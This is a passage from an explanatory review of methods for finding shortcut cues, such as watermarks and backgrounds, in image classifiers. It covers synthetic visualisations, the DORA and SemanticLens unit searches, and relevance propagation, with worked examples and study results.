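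Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the first task again in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, with 767 units from nine networks, including newer designs and two CLIP models. Chance accuracy is 50 per cent in all three studies.

| Study | Participants | Natural | Synthetic | No references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, first experiment | 10 | 92% | 82% | Close to 50% |
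| Second experiment, nine strongest and nine weakest images | 23 | 91% | 72% | – |
| Second experiment, one strongest image | 23 | 73% | 64% | – |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021, covered photographs | 323 | 66–67% | 67% | 60% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023, nine networks | Over 1,900 | About 80% | Lower for every network | – |

In the covered-photograph task, natural images no longer helped participants more than synthetic images did; the two types helped about equally, and showing both together was no better. Always choosing the version in which the main object was least covered would have been right 63 per cent of the time, so participants gained little from any of the images. This is weak support for the idea that synthetic images make causes clear to people, although the patches had a fixed size and shape and could not always cover exactly the part that mattered.

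The 2023 study also found that people's understanding of a unit did not extend far beyond its most extreme responses. For two of the networks, the researchers replaced the most and least activating test photographs with slightly less extreme ones. People's accuracy dropped sharply with natural reference images and fell almost to chance with synthetic ones. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet.

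Expertise made no significant difference in the experiments of Borowski and colleagues. Using channels hand-picked for their clear images did not help much either.

### Making the images look more natural

Synthetic images from newer networks are often full of repeated patterns. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) introduced a method called MACO to deal with this. MACO treats an image as a sum of waves, each with a strength and a phase, which is the wave's position. It keeps the strengths fixed at values typical of photographs and changes only the phases.

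*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) makes a synthetic picture's activations in earlier layers resemble those of real reference pictures, instead of maximising the unit's activation. The references are random pictures of the class for an output unit and strongly activating patches for an inner unit. The algorithm sorts each channel's activations by size in both the real and synthetic pictures, then compares the two lists. If a channel has the values 0, 0, 0 and 5 at four positions in a real picture and 5, 5, 5 and 5 in the synthetic one, the comparison pushes three of the fives down. This discourages repetition without specifying where the one strong response should be.

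The resulting images are much easier to recognise. Görgün and colleagues used a separate CLIP model to classify images made from a ResNet50 classifier. It correctly classified 67 per cent of their images, compared with 13 per cent of MACO's and 69 per cent of real photographs. Participants in their 58-person study also rated the new images higher than those from older methods, but the study did not test whether the new images were more useful than photographs.

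A recognisable image may not be what an auditor needs. If a network recognised huskies by snow alone, an accurate image for "husky" would show snow, and CLIP would probably not call it a husky. The reference pictures can also bring back the correlations that optimisation was supposed to remove. For inner units, Görgün and colleagues reduce this risk by weighting activations by their relevance to the unit, so that grass behind an animal has little weight if the unit responds to the animal's ears. The result then depends partly on layer-wise relevance propagation.

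### What a generator adds

Diffusion models, which can produce realistic pictures from a text prompt, offer another way to avoid noise. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) starts with a sentence that has some words missing. A language model fills the gaps, the diffusion model generates a picture from the sentence, and the classifier processes the picture. The algorithm then adjusts a set of numbers that steers the language model's choice of words, so that the next picture activates the chosen unit more strongly. The method doesn't require the classifier's training data.

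In one example, people had labelled the five most active features for "dog sled" in a ResNet50 classifier as spurious. DEXTER's pictures and descriptions of these features helped to show what they were, and none of the five included a sled.

But the diffusion model has also learned from photographs, and many of those probably show dog sleds on snow. If the prompt mentions a sled, it may add snow whether or not the classifier responds to snow. Olah and colleagues had already warned that with a learned model of natural images, it may be unclear what comes from the network being explained and what from that model.

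An experiment by Carnemolla and colleagues suggests how much the generator can contribute. They compared how often pictures activated the target when made from optimised prompts and from prompts containing only the class name. For 15 classes labelled with genuine features, the class name alone succeeded in 86 per cent of pictures and the optimised prompts in 88 per cent. For 15 classes labelled with spurious features, the figures were 43 and 63 per cent. Results varied widely between classes, but for the genuine features, what the generator had learned about the class was usually enough to activate the target.

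A prompt may also be too crude to describe what a unit detects. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that translating an image into a prompt loses information, and loses more for units inside the network than for class outputs. A scanner mark with no common name would probably be hard to find this way.

The final image may also contain details left over from the starting image. For example, *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), which visualises features inside a diffusion model, starts the optimisation from an image already steered towards the feature.

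### Written descriptions

Some methods turn the images into text. DEXTER generates 50 pictures for a class, captions each with a vision-language model and uses the captions to write a report on the classifier's possible biases. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) explains single predictions, and makes a MACO image of the units that contributed to the prediction as a step towards describing those units in words.

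Carnemolla and colleagues tested their reports on two classifiers that distinguished people in their twenties from people in their fifties. One was trained on data with too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older group, and the other was trained on balanced data. Participants gave the reports average scores of about 4 out of 5. But they already knew about the biases in the data, so the scores do not show whether a report would have alerted them to an unknown bias.

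In another test, Carnemolla and colleagues added the most prominent visual cue from each report to the image prompt. The classifier's activation rose, which suggests that the language model had not invented the cue. An auditor should still look at the pictures a description is based on, because any error in them can end up in the description.

### Choosing between them

An auditor with access to the training data should usually begin with photographs from several blocks, shown next to some that barely activate the unit. People find photographs easier to understand, and they can show a shortcut exactly as it appears in the data.

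Synthetic images are better when the training data are unavailable, as with many downloaded models, or when the photographs all share several cues that the auditor cannot separate. For the husky score, a synthetic image with dogs and no snow would weaken the suspicion that the network relies on snow. It would not rule this out, because the optimisation may have found only one of several things that raise the score, and even a clear synthetic image can misrepresent what the network responds to.

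Generator-based images are useful when the ordinary synthetic ones are unreadable. The auditor should then also generate pictures from the class name alone, without the classifier, and be wary of any detail that appears in both sets. If snow is just as common in the pictures made without the classifier, the auditor can learn little about the network from it.

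## How can suspicious units be found among thousands?

A layer of an image classifier can have a thousand units or more, so an auditor cannot study the images for every one. Bykov and colleagues proposed measuring how similarly the units in a layer respond, then looking first at those that are unlike the others. They expected to find shortcuts among these outliers, because a watermark has little in common with the animals and objects an ImageNet classifier has to recognise.

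### A distance between two units

To compare units i and j, the method takes the images that activate each unit most, either photographs or synthetic ones, and runs both sets through the network. It records the mean activation of i and of j on i's images as one pair of numbers, rᵢⱼ, and their mean activations on j's images as another pair, rⱼᵢ. We can draw each pair as an arrow in a plane. If both units respond to both sets of images, the arrows point in similar directions. The Extreme-Activation distance turns the angle between them into a number:

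d(i, j) = √((1 − cos(rᵢⱼ, rⱼᵢ)) / 2)

Suppose i has a mean activation of 10 on its own images and 1 on j's, while j has 8 on its own images and 2 on i's. The arrows are (10, 2) and (1, 8). Their cosine is (10 × 1 + 2 × 8) / (√104 × √65) ≈ 0.32, so the distance is about 0.58. If the arrows were (10, 7) and (6, 8), the cosine would be about 0.95 and the distance about 0.16.

The distance is 0 when the arrows point the same way and about 0.71 when they are perpendicular, which happens when neither unit responds to the other's images. Larger values, up to 1, mean that the images for one unit push the other's activation below zero.

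An auditor can also look at the images to find out why two units are close. For example, the ResNet18 output units for "zebra" and "lionfish" each respond strongly to photographs of the other animal, and both animals have black and white stripes.

With photographs, the method first rescales each unit's activations to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the dataset. With synthetic images there may be no dataset, so it uses the raw activations, and the distance depends on each unit's baseline. If j's activation in the first example were 10 points higher on every image, the arrows would be (10, 12) and (1, 18), and the distance would fall from 0.58 to 0.31, although j would separate the two sets of images as well as before. Bykov and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but found that the angles usually stayed similar in practice. They call the version with synthetic images DORA,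 for Data-agnOstic Representation Analysis.

A layer-wise distance uses the same formula but gives each arrow one number for every unit in the layer. If the layer in the first example has a third unit with a mean activation of 9 on both sets of images, the arrows become (10, 2, 9) and (1, 8, 9), and the distance drops from 0.58 to 0.42. Two units can therefore be close even if they barely respond to each other's images, as long as those images have similar effects on the rest of the layer.

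### Maps and outliers

A layer with 512 units has 130,816 pairs of units, too many distances for anyone to read. Bykov and colleagues therefore use UMAP, an algorithm similar to t-SNE, to draw a map of the layer in which each point is a unit. The idea comes from Carter and colleagues' 2019 activation atlas, which maps the activation patterns that pictures produce in a layer rather than the units. On the map of ResNet18's 1,000 output units, related classes form visible clusters.

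The auditor can search the map for odd clusters or let an algorithm find outliers. The researchers mostly used the local outlier factor, which compares the density of points around a unit with the density around its neighbours. A unit in a sparse spot next to a dense cluster gets a high score. The auditor chooses what share of the units to flag, for example the top 1 per cent.

### Testing the distance

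Bykov and colleagues first checked whether units for similar concepts are close together. They used output units, because each has a class name, and compared the distances between these units with four measures of how much the class names differ in meaning. Three measures came from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, and the fourth came from a language model. They tested eight networks trained on ImageNet and eight trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes.

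A second test used a ResNet18 network trained on the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, a set of ordinary photographs, and the ten classes of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Five outlier detection algorithms had to pick out the ten digit outputs using only the distances. The table compares the results with those of Pearson distance, which uses the ordinary correlation between two units' activations over the whole dataset.

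| Distance | Correlation with meaning, ImageNet | Correlation with meaning, CIFAR-100 | AUC for digits, mean of five algorithms | AUC for digits, local outlier factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair-wise, photographs | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Layer-wise, photographs | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Pair-wise, synthetic images | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Layer-wise, synthetic images | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
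| Pearson | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.53 |

The layer-wise distance with photographs agreed best with meaning. The synthetic versions did slightly worse than Pearson distance here, but they don't need a dataset. A perfect correlation wouldn't be desirable, because a network can reasonably group things by appearance. The researchers warn against treating agreement with WordNet as the goal.

The digit test is closer to the problem an auditor faces, and the new distance did better on average. But the results depended as much on the outlier detection algorithm as on the distance. With a one-class support vector machine, for example, Pearson distance had an AUC of 1.00 and the layer-wise synthetic distance only 0.72. The test was fairly easy, because white digits on a black background look nothing like photographs. A unit that responds to watermarks on photographs could be much less of an outlier.

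### Watermark detectors in ImageNet classifiers

The researchers then applied DORA to the last layer before the output in three widely used ImageNet classifiers. ImageNet has no class for watermarks, but some of its photographs have Chinese characters printed over them. The synthetic images for several of the outlier units were full of shapes resembling written characters.

| Network | Units in the layer | Share flagged | Units flagged | Units identified as character detectors |
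|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 512 | 1% | 6 | 1 (Chinese) |
| MobileNetV2 | 1,280 | 1% | 13 | 4 (Chinese) |
| DenseNet121 | 1,024 | 1% | 10 | 1 (Chinese) |
| DenseNet121 | 1,024 | 3.5% | 35 | At least 2 (Chinese and Latin) |

To check what these units detect, Bykov and colleagues built a probe set from 998 ImageNet pictures. They copied each picture and printed seven characters, chosen at random from the 20 most common Chinese characters, at a random place on the copy. They made another set with Latin letters. The two versions of a picture differ only in the characters, so a difference in activation cannot come from the object in the picture. Because the characters are random, a unit cannot score well by responding only to a particular word.

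The score was the AUC for separating pictures with characters from pictures without them. A unit can respond to characters every time and still score well below 1. Suppose a unit's activations on three pictures are 1, 4 and 7, and adding characters raises them to 2, 5 and 8. The picture with characters has the higher activation in only 6 of the 9 possible comparisons, so the AUC is 0.67. A high AUC means that the characters affect the unit's activation more than most of the other differences between pictures do.

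Unit 154 of ResNet18 detected Chinese characters with an AUC of 0.94, the highest in its layer. Several of the training photographs that activated it most had Chinese watermarks, so the synthetic images, the photographs and the probe set all indicated the same cue. Six neighbouring units on the map were also sensitive to the characters, although the algorithm had flagged none of them. The sensitive units in MobileNetV2 also formed a cluster. The neighbours of any suspicious outlier are therefore worth checking.

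To find which classes might be affected, the researchers ran the synthetic images for the ResNet18 cluster through the whole network. The most frequent predictions included "carton", "swab", "apron", "monitor" and "broom". The synthetic images they made for those output units again contained shapes like Chinese characters. Other researchers had already linked Chinese watermarks to "carton", but it was less obvious that the other classes might be affected.

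### What happens after fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a network trained on ImageNet, which means they continue its training on their own data. Bykov and colleagues fine-tuned DenseNet121 on CheXpert, a collection of over 220,000 chest X-rays, updating all of the network's weights. Unit 427 detected Latin text with an AUC of 0.84 before fine-tuning and 0.81 afterwards. Unit 768 still detected Chinese characters, and both units remained outliers.

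The researchers conclude that the Clever Hans effect persisted, but their measurements show only that the units still encode text, not that the diagnoses rely on it. The result is still concerning because X-rays often carry printed letters, for instance to mark the left or right side. A network that already detects text may easily learn to use such marks if they correlate with a disease.

### What the outlier list leaves out

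Many outliers are harmless. In the last layer of a CLIP network, DORA flagged 6 of 2,048 units. The strongest outlier responded to white backgrounds, which is unusual for a unit so late in a network. The other five seemed to detect rare but natural concepts, and Bykov and colleagues could not conclude that any of them were undesirable.

An auditor can also miss a unit by setting the threshold too strictly. The Latin text detector in DenseNet121 was not among the top 1 per cent of outliers, and appeared only when the researchers widened the cutoff to the top 3.5 per cent. They had little reason to stop there, and each increase means more images to inspect.

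A more fundamental problem is that units that detect a shortcut are not outliers if there are many of them. Bykov and colleagues acknowledge this, and their CLIP map contains an example, a cluster of five units that respond to pornographic images. They found it by exploring the map by hand, as none of the five was on the outlier list. The distance also averages over all of a unit's images, so it can be misleading if the unit responds to several unrelated things.

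### How common are the watermark units?

An auditor who suspects a particular cue can skip outlier detection and test every unit on a probe set. Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, did this with 20 ImageNet networks, including newer transformers and older designs such as AlexNet. They used four kinds of random watermark: Chinese characters, Latin letters, Hindi characters and digits.

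Output units separated pictures with and without Chinese watermarks much better than they did for Latin, Hindi or numeric watermarks. The outputs most sensitive to those other three kinds belonged to classes such as "web site" and "book jacket", where text is a sensible thing to look for, while the outputs most sensitive to Chinese watermarks belonged to objects with no special connection to writing, including "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". These differences make the Chinese result look like Clever Hans behaviour rather than a general ability to detect text.

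Some outputs had an AUC far below 0.5 because Chinese watermarks lowered their activation. To count these as sensitive too, the researchers used the larger of the AUC and 1 minus the AUC, so an output with an AUC of 0.1 scores the same as one with 0.9. By this measure, nearly all of the networks had sensitive outputs, and GoogLeNet had 285 out of 1,000. An auditor looking for a few odd outputs could hardly treat more than a quarter of GoogLeNet's outputs as outliers.

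However, a score can fall for more than one reason. If a watermark raises the score for "carton", it may lower other scores merely because it makes the picture look less like an ordinary photograph of anything else, not because the network has learned that, for example, pictures of a certain bird never have watermarks.

Bykov and colleagues also tested a simple repair. They removed the units most sensitive to Chinese watermarks from a DenseNet161 network, then trained a new output layer on Caltech-256, another collection of photographs, while keeping the network's other weights fixed. Removing just the top 0.5 per cent of units made the new outputs much less sensitive to the watermarks, and removing as many as 10 per cent had no significant effect on accuracy. The auditor has to know the cue to rank the units, so this method can remove a known shortcut but can't find a new one.

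### Comparing behaviour with meaning

The output units for "broom" and "safe" in ResNet18 are close together by the Extreme-Activation distance, although the objects look nothing alike. Bykov and colleagues examined four photographs that strongly activated both units and found that the pictures had only a watermark in common. *Finding Spurious Correlations with Function-Semantic Contrast Analysis* (Bykov, Kopf and Höhne, 2023) turned this observation into a systematic search for pairs of classes whose units behave similarly even though their meanings are far apart.

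They measure behaviour with the pair-wise distance on photographs, and meaning with the Wu–Palmer distance in WordNet. If two words are b and c steps below the top of the hierarchy, and their most specific shared category is a steps below it, their distance is

1 − 2a / (b + c)

If two dog breeds are each 12 steps down and share a category at step 11, their distance is 1 − 22/24 ≈ 0.08. For two household objects that are each 8 steps down and share a category only at step 4, the distance is 1 − 8/16 = 0.5.

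The two kinds of distance have different scales, so the method converts each to its percentile among all pairs, then subtracts the behaviour percentile from the meaning percentile. If a pair is farther apart in meaning than 70 per cent of pairs, but farther apart in behaviour than only 1 per cent, its contrast score is 0.70 − 0.01 = 0.69. The auditor examines the pairs with the highest scores first.

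Bykov and colleagues tested the ranking on the known watermark problem. They selected the outputs that detected Chinese watermarks with an AUC above 0.9, which gave 21 outputs (210 pairs) in GoogLeNet and 22 outputs (231 pairs) in DenseNet161. (The earlier study counted 285 outputs in GoogLeNet, which shows how strongly the count depends on the criterion.) They then kept the 2.5 per cent of pairs that behaved most alike and ranked those by contrast score.

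| Pairs inspected, from the top | Known watermark pairs found, GoogLeNet (of 210) | Known watermark pairs found, DenseNet161 (of 231) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 38 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 52 | 42 |

There are 499,500 pairs in total, so 10,000 random pairs would include only four or five of the known ones. The method finds far more, but much of the improvement comes from the first step alone, which selects pairs by closeness in behaviour. That step leaves 2.5 per cent of all pairs, or about 12,500, and the top 10,000 contain most of these. Ranking by meaning seems to help somewhat in the first 5,000 pairs, but an auditor who stopped at 1,000 would have found none of the known pairs in DenseNet161.

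In a separate search of DenseNet161, the researchers considered only the closest 1 per cent of pairs and inspected the 1,000 with the highest contrast scores in about three hours. This time they found classes connected by watermarks, among them "safe", "apron" and "carton". They attributed 32 per cent of the pairs to objects that often appear together or have wrong labels, 12.3 per cent to shared backgrounds such as snow, and 2.6 per cent to unnatural cues such as watermarks. The rest were mostly harmless similarities. For example, "snow leopard" and "crossword puzzle" are close because both outputs respond to black and white patterns.

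One new discovery was a link between "diaper" and "rocking chair", which are both associated with young children. Many of the training photographs for "rocking chair" show a child sitting in one. Pasting a picture of a child onto a picture of a chair shifted the prediction towards "rocking chair", which is better evidence of the link than the distance alone.

The method needs a name for every unit, so it works for outputs but not directly for units inside the network. It also can detect only cues that two classes share, so it would probably have missed a source tag that appeared only in images of horses. DORA might have found a single unit inside the network that detected the tag, but it could miss a cue that affects hundreds of outputs.

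### Searching for units with words

Newer methods let an auditor type in a suspected shortcut and see which units match. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) collect about 30 photographs that strongly activate a unit and crop them to the parts that matter for its activation. A second network, a CLIP model, converts each crop into a list of numbers, and the average of these lists represents the unit. CLIP also converts text into such lists, so the auditor can compare every unit with a word such as "watermark". The method subtracts each unit's similarity to an empty text so that units that are similar to text in general do not rank highest.

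With this search, Dreyer and colleagues found units for watermarks and other printed text in a ResNet50 classifier. They note that earlier studies had found such units more or less by chance. SemanticLens can also draw a UMAP map of a layer, but on this map units are close together when the second network represents their photographs similarly. These units may not behave similarly in the network under audit. For example, the classifier may have one "stripes" unit for zebras and another for striped fish, and use the two quite differently.

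A word search finds only shortcuts that the auditor can name. To look for others, Dreyer and colleagues listed the concepts they expected and inspected the units that matched none of them better than they matched the empty text. For the class "ox", these included units for Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, all of which tend to appear in ImageNet's ox photographs. Unlike outlier detection, this method can flag a unit even if hundreds of others are like it. However, what counts as unexpected depends on the list, and a unit that responds to several things, or to something very abstract, may match nothing on it without being a problem.

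*WASP* (2024) applies a similar idea to output units, but compares the weights of the final layer with text. During training, these weights drift away from the name of their class and towards concepts that correlate with it. The method ranks the concepts that raise a class's score and flags the highest-ranking ones that are not part of the class's meaning. The auditor gets a list of words for each class and doesn't have to interpret any images. Like DEXTER's prompts, though, the list will probably miss cues that have no common name.

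## How can one tell which units a class prediction uses?

A unit that responds to a shortcut matters for a class only if its activity changes that class's score. Suppose the score for "boat" is a weighted sum of the activations in the last hidden layer. On one picture, a unit that responds to tags has an activation of 9, but its weight for "boat" is 0, so it adds nothing to the score. A unit that responds to hulls has an activation of 2 and a weight of 3, so it adds 6. An auditor who ranked the two units by activation would wrongly put the tag unit first.

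Multiplying a unit's activation by its weight gives its contribution to the class score only in the last hidden layer. A unit in an earlier layer affects the score through many later units, so the auditor needs a method such as layer-wise relevance propagation to estimate its contribution.

### One heatmap per unit

Layer-wise relevance propagation computes a relevance for every unit on its way back to the pixels, but the finished heatmap mixes the contributions of all the units. Concept Relevance Propagation, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2022, keeps them apart. The auditor selects one or more units in a layer, and the algorithm sets the relevance of all the other units in that layer to zero before it continues towards the pixels. The share that unit j passes down to unit i is then

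Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · mⱼ · Rⱼ

where zⱼ is the total input to unit j, and mⱼ is 1 if the auditor selected unit j and 0 if not. In the toy network from the first section, "boat" had a score of 9, of which hidden unit 1 received 8 points and hidden unit 2 received 1.

| Units selected | Tag pixel | Hull pixel | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit 1 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Hidden unit 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Both (the ordinary heatmap) | 5.5 | 3.5 | 9 |

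Each unit's heatmap adds up to that unit's relevance, so the auditor can rank the units by these sums. Averaging the relevance over many pictures of a class gives a ranking for the class.

In the picture of the northern flicker, the ordinary heatmap highlighted the bird's head. The most relevant unit responded to dotted textures, and its own heatmap covered the torso. Other units responded to red spots and black eyes. The researchers chose these descriptions by looking at example pictures for each unit and judging what the pictures had in common.

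An auditor can also add up each unit's relevance within one region of an image to find which units the prediction used there. Achtibat and colleagues did this for a picture of a safe with a watermark, using a VGG-16 network trained on ImageNet. They ranked the units by their relevance in the watermark's area and switched off the top 20 one after another. The units had helped the prediction, but the network could still recognise the safe without them. In this one picture, then, the watermark contributed to the score without deciding the answer.

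Relevance can also distinguish units that seem interchangeable. When Achtibat and colleagues grouped units by activation, one cluster contained several units that responded to buttons and keys. On a picture of a remote control, the two units for round buttons had positive relevance and a unit for keyboard keys had negative relevance. On a picture of a laptop, the signs were almost reversed. An auditor who treated the cluster as a single "button" detector would have missed this difference.

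### Pictures in which the unit mattered

Relevance maximisation, from the same paper, differs from activation maximisation in that it selects the pictures in which a unit contributed most to a prediction. For a channel with responses zᵢ and relevances Rᵢ at positions i, the two methods rank each picture x by

activation maximisation: Σᵢ zᵢ(x)

relevance maximisation: Σᵢ Rᵢ(x | class)

or by the largest single value instead of the sum. Delzer and Bender describe relevance maximisation as synthesising inputs, but Achtibat and colleagues define it as a way of choosing pictures from an existing dataset. The class can be the true one, the predicted one or any other, so the same unit can have a different set of pictures for each class.

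Activation maximisation and relevance maximisation can choose different pictures for the same unit. Suppose a unit responds to thin white strokes, and its only connection leads to a later unit that is active when strokes form letters. On a picture of a white fence, the stroke unit has an activation of 9 but receives no relevance, because the letter unit is inactive. On a picture with a watermark, the stroke unit has an activation of only 4, but the letter unit is active and passes back a relevance of 3. Activation maximisation would therefore choose the fence, while relevance maximisation would choose the watermark.

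In the last hidden layer, ranking pictures by relevance instead of activation makes little difference for a single class. Under the simplest rule, a unit's relevance there is its activation times a fixed weight, so if the weight is positive, both rankings are the same.

The VGG-16 network had units similar to the invented unit. The most relevant units in the safe's watermark seemed, judging by activation, to detect white strokes. But the pictures in which they had the highest relevance suggested that the network used them mainly to detect written characters. Achtibat and colleagues then searched for other classes in which one of these units, number 361, had high relevance, and found similar watermarks on pictures of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers. The network also used the unit for a puma's whiskers and spider webs, so removing it could damage legitimate predictions.

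Achtibat and colleagues also tested whether such explanations help non-experts. They trained one classifier to use a black border around the picture and another to ignore it. Participants, 25 for each of five explanation methods, knew about the border and had to decide whether it had affected a prediction. With unit heatmaps and relevance-based example pictures, they recognised 89 per cent of the cases in which the border had affected the prediction and 73 per cent of those in which it had not. Grad-CAM, an ordinary heatmap method, came second with 75 and 53 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

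The participants who saw the new explanations still raised a false alarm in more than a quarter of the harmless cases. They also rated these explanations the least clear. The result is weak evidence about how well people can find an unknown shortcut, because all participants had been told what to look for.

### Typical and unusual predictions

Hundreds of units may contribute to each prediction, and a class can have over a thousand pictures. To summarise these predictions, *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) represents each one as a list, ν, of the relevance of every unit in a layer. It then clusters the lists within a class. This resembles the version of SpRAy that clusters the relevance of units instead of pixels.

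The method describes the lists for a class with a Gaussian mixture model:

p(ν) = Σᵢ λᵢ · N(ν; μᵢ, Σᵢ)

Each term stands for one cluster. N is a normal distribution with centre μᵢ and covariance matrix Σᵢ, which describes how the relevances vary around the centre, and λᵢ is the cluster's share of the predictions. The centre serves as a prototype, a typical strategy for the class, and the auditor examines it by looking at the picture closest to it. A low p(ν) means the prediction is unusual.

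Suppose the boat class has two prototypes. In the first, the hull unit has a relevance of 6 and the tag unit has 0. In the second, the hull has 1 and the tag has 5. Within each cluster, the relevances vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, so about 95 per cent of the cluster's predictions lie within 2.4 of its centre. A new prediction with 5 for the hull and 3 for the tag is 3.2 away from the first prototype and 4.5 away from the second. It is closer to the hull strategy but unusual for it. Subtracting the first prototype shows that the tag's relevance is 3 points higher than expected and the hull's is 1 point lower.

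For the ImageNet class "carton", the most characteristic unit of the prototype responded to Chinese watermarks. An auditor who looked only for outliers would have missed this, because the network normally used the watermark to predict the class. The outliers instead revealed a cluster of pictures of cats sitting in cartons, in which cat features raised the score for "carton". When Dreyer and colleagues allowed more prototypes, those pictures got their own prototype. Other prototypes showed dogs with tennis balls and white wolves behind fences. Some revealed labelling errors, such as tigers labelled "tiger cat".

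A prediction can also look typical for a bad reason. A network classified a blurred picture from an unrelated dataset as a "Windsor tie", and the method did not flag it. Many training pictures of ties have low resolution, and a unit for blur was highly relevant to both the prototype and the new picture.

How well this works depends on the propagation rule. Dreyer and colleagues compared several ways of computing the lists in three ImageNet networks. In one test, the method had to sort new pictures into eight related animal classes, where random guessing is right 12.5 per cent of the time. In another, it had to detect pictures from other, similar classes. The ε-rule is the simple proportional rule with a small number added to the denominator, and a composite uses different rules in different layers. The ranges cover the three networks.

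| Numbers in the list | Pictures assigned to the right class | AUC for outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance, ε-rule | 56.4–71.3% | 0.71–0.83 |
| Relevance, composite of rules | 42.3–56.5% | 0.66–0.73 |
| Mean activation | 24.8–41.6% | 0.56–0.61 |
| Maximum activation | 27.5–39.5% | 0.54–0.58 |

Relevance did better than activation, but the two sets of rules differed from each other nearly as much as the composite differed from activation. The composite had the advantage that its prototypes changed less when the researchers used different subsets of the pictures. No rule was best on every measure, so an auditor should check whether a suspicious prototype also appears under another rule.

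Layers near the output generally gave better results, as they did for most of the shortcuts in Delzer and Bender's test of SpRAy. The auditor also has to choose the number of prototypes. Small classes are a problem because the method has to estimate covariances. A covariance matrix for 512 units has 131,328 distinct entries, while an ImageNet class has about 1,300 training pictures.

### Asking people about the top units

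Ranking units by contribution does not show whether a unit responds to part of the object or to something that merely appears with it. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) asked people to judge this. They defined a feature as core for a class if it is always part of the object, and as spurious if it tends to appear with the object but is not part of it. Under an earlier definition, a feature was spurious if it could be removed without changing the label, which led people to call a dog's legs spurious.

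The researchers took the units from the last hidden layer of a ResNet50 classifier with adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand small changes to a picture that are meant to mislead it. Units in such networks tend to be easier to interpret. The researchers calculated a unit's importance for a class by multiplying its mean activation on the pictures that the network assigned to the class by its weight for that class. For each class, they kept the five most important of the 2,048 units.

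Five online workers judged each unit. They saw the five pictures from the class that activated the unit most, heatmaps of where it responded, and versions of the pictures that an algorithm had altered to increase the activation. They also saw a definition of the class and three example pictures. Each worker decided whether the unit responded to the main object, another object or the background, and the majority answer counted.

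Singla and Feizi also tested whether five pictures were enough to identify what a unit responds to. For each spurious unit, they took the 65 pictures of the class that activated it most. Workers compared the heatmaps of the top five of these with those of the bottom five and said whether both sets highlighted the same thing. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* later extended the labels to all of ImageNet, and its totals include the earlier labels.

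| | Singla and Feizi | *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 232 | 1,000 |
| Pairs of class and unit | 1,160 | 5,000 |
| Spurious pairs | 160 (14%) | 630 (13%) |
| Classes with at least one | 93 | 357 |
| Classes with all five spurious | 3 | 15 |
| Spurious pairs that passed the second check | 152 (95%) | 547 (87%) |

The 232 classes were mostly ones with especially high or low accuracy, so the full set gives a better idea of how common such units are. The second check shows that a unit's pictures have something in common, but not how firmly people agreed that it was spurious.

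Singla and Feizi then used the heatmaps to test a standard ResNet50 network by adding noise to the regions where a unit responded. For "drake", a male duck, the network was right on 95.4 per cent of the pictures. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on any of the core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core region. The pattern was similar when they made the total amount of noise about equal.

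This procedure can miss shortcuts. The units come from the adversarially trained network, so they may not include a cue that only the standard network has learned. Spurious units were more common in fourth and fifth place than higher up, which suggests that more lie below the cutoff. Singla and Feizi warn that heatmaps may not reveal cues without a clear location, such as a person's gender. Whether water counts as a shortcut for a duck also depends on what the classifier is for, which was not part of the workers' definition.

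### Comparing units with what the task needs

SemanticLens replaces the workers with a second network, the CLIP model from the previous section. Dreyer and colleagues use it not only to search for units with words but also to audit a whole class. The auditor writes one list of valid concepts and one of spurious concepts, and every unit gets a score for each list:

a = max over the concepts c in the list of [s(c, unit) − s(empty text, unit)]

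Here s is the cosine similarity between two embeddings, the lists of numbers CLIP uses to represent the unit and the text. If a unit's similarity is 0.20 to "curved horns", 0.31 to "palm tree" and 0.22 to the empty text, its valid score is −0.02 and its spurious score is 0.09. The method then adds the unit's relevance for the class, computed with Concept Relevance Propagation, so that the auditor can ignore palm tree units that the class doesn't use.

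To test how much palm trees, carts and Indian people affect the ResNet50 network's score for "ox", the researchers generated pictures that showed these things but no ox. When the pictures contained only one of the three, the "ox" score separated real ox pictures from generated ones with an AUC above 0.98. With all three, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five predictions for more than half of the pictures. The cues therefore raised the score most in combination, which an auditor would have missed by testing them one at a time.

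Dreyer and colleagues audited 26 more classes and found spurious or background features in every one, including snow for "shovel" and children for "screwdriver". To predict "steel drum", the network used a unit that responds to people with dark skin.

The results depend on what the second network, the embedding model, can distinguish. For a classifier of skin lesions, the researchers used a CLIP model trained on pictures of skin instead of a general one. When they compared computed similarities between units with human judgements, the agreement varied by embedding model, and newer CLIP models did better. If the embedding model cannot distinguish a scanner mark from ordinary background, a unit that detects the mark will probably look harmless.

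A plausible label can also be incomplete. One unit for "ox" matched the words "long fur", but the researchers traced its relevance to the layer below and found that it depended on a unit for grass. The "ox" unit seemed to detect long-furred animals on green grass.

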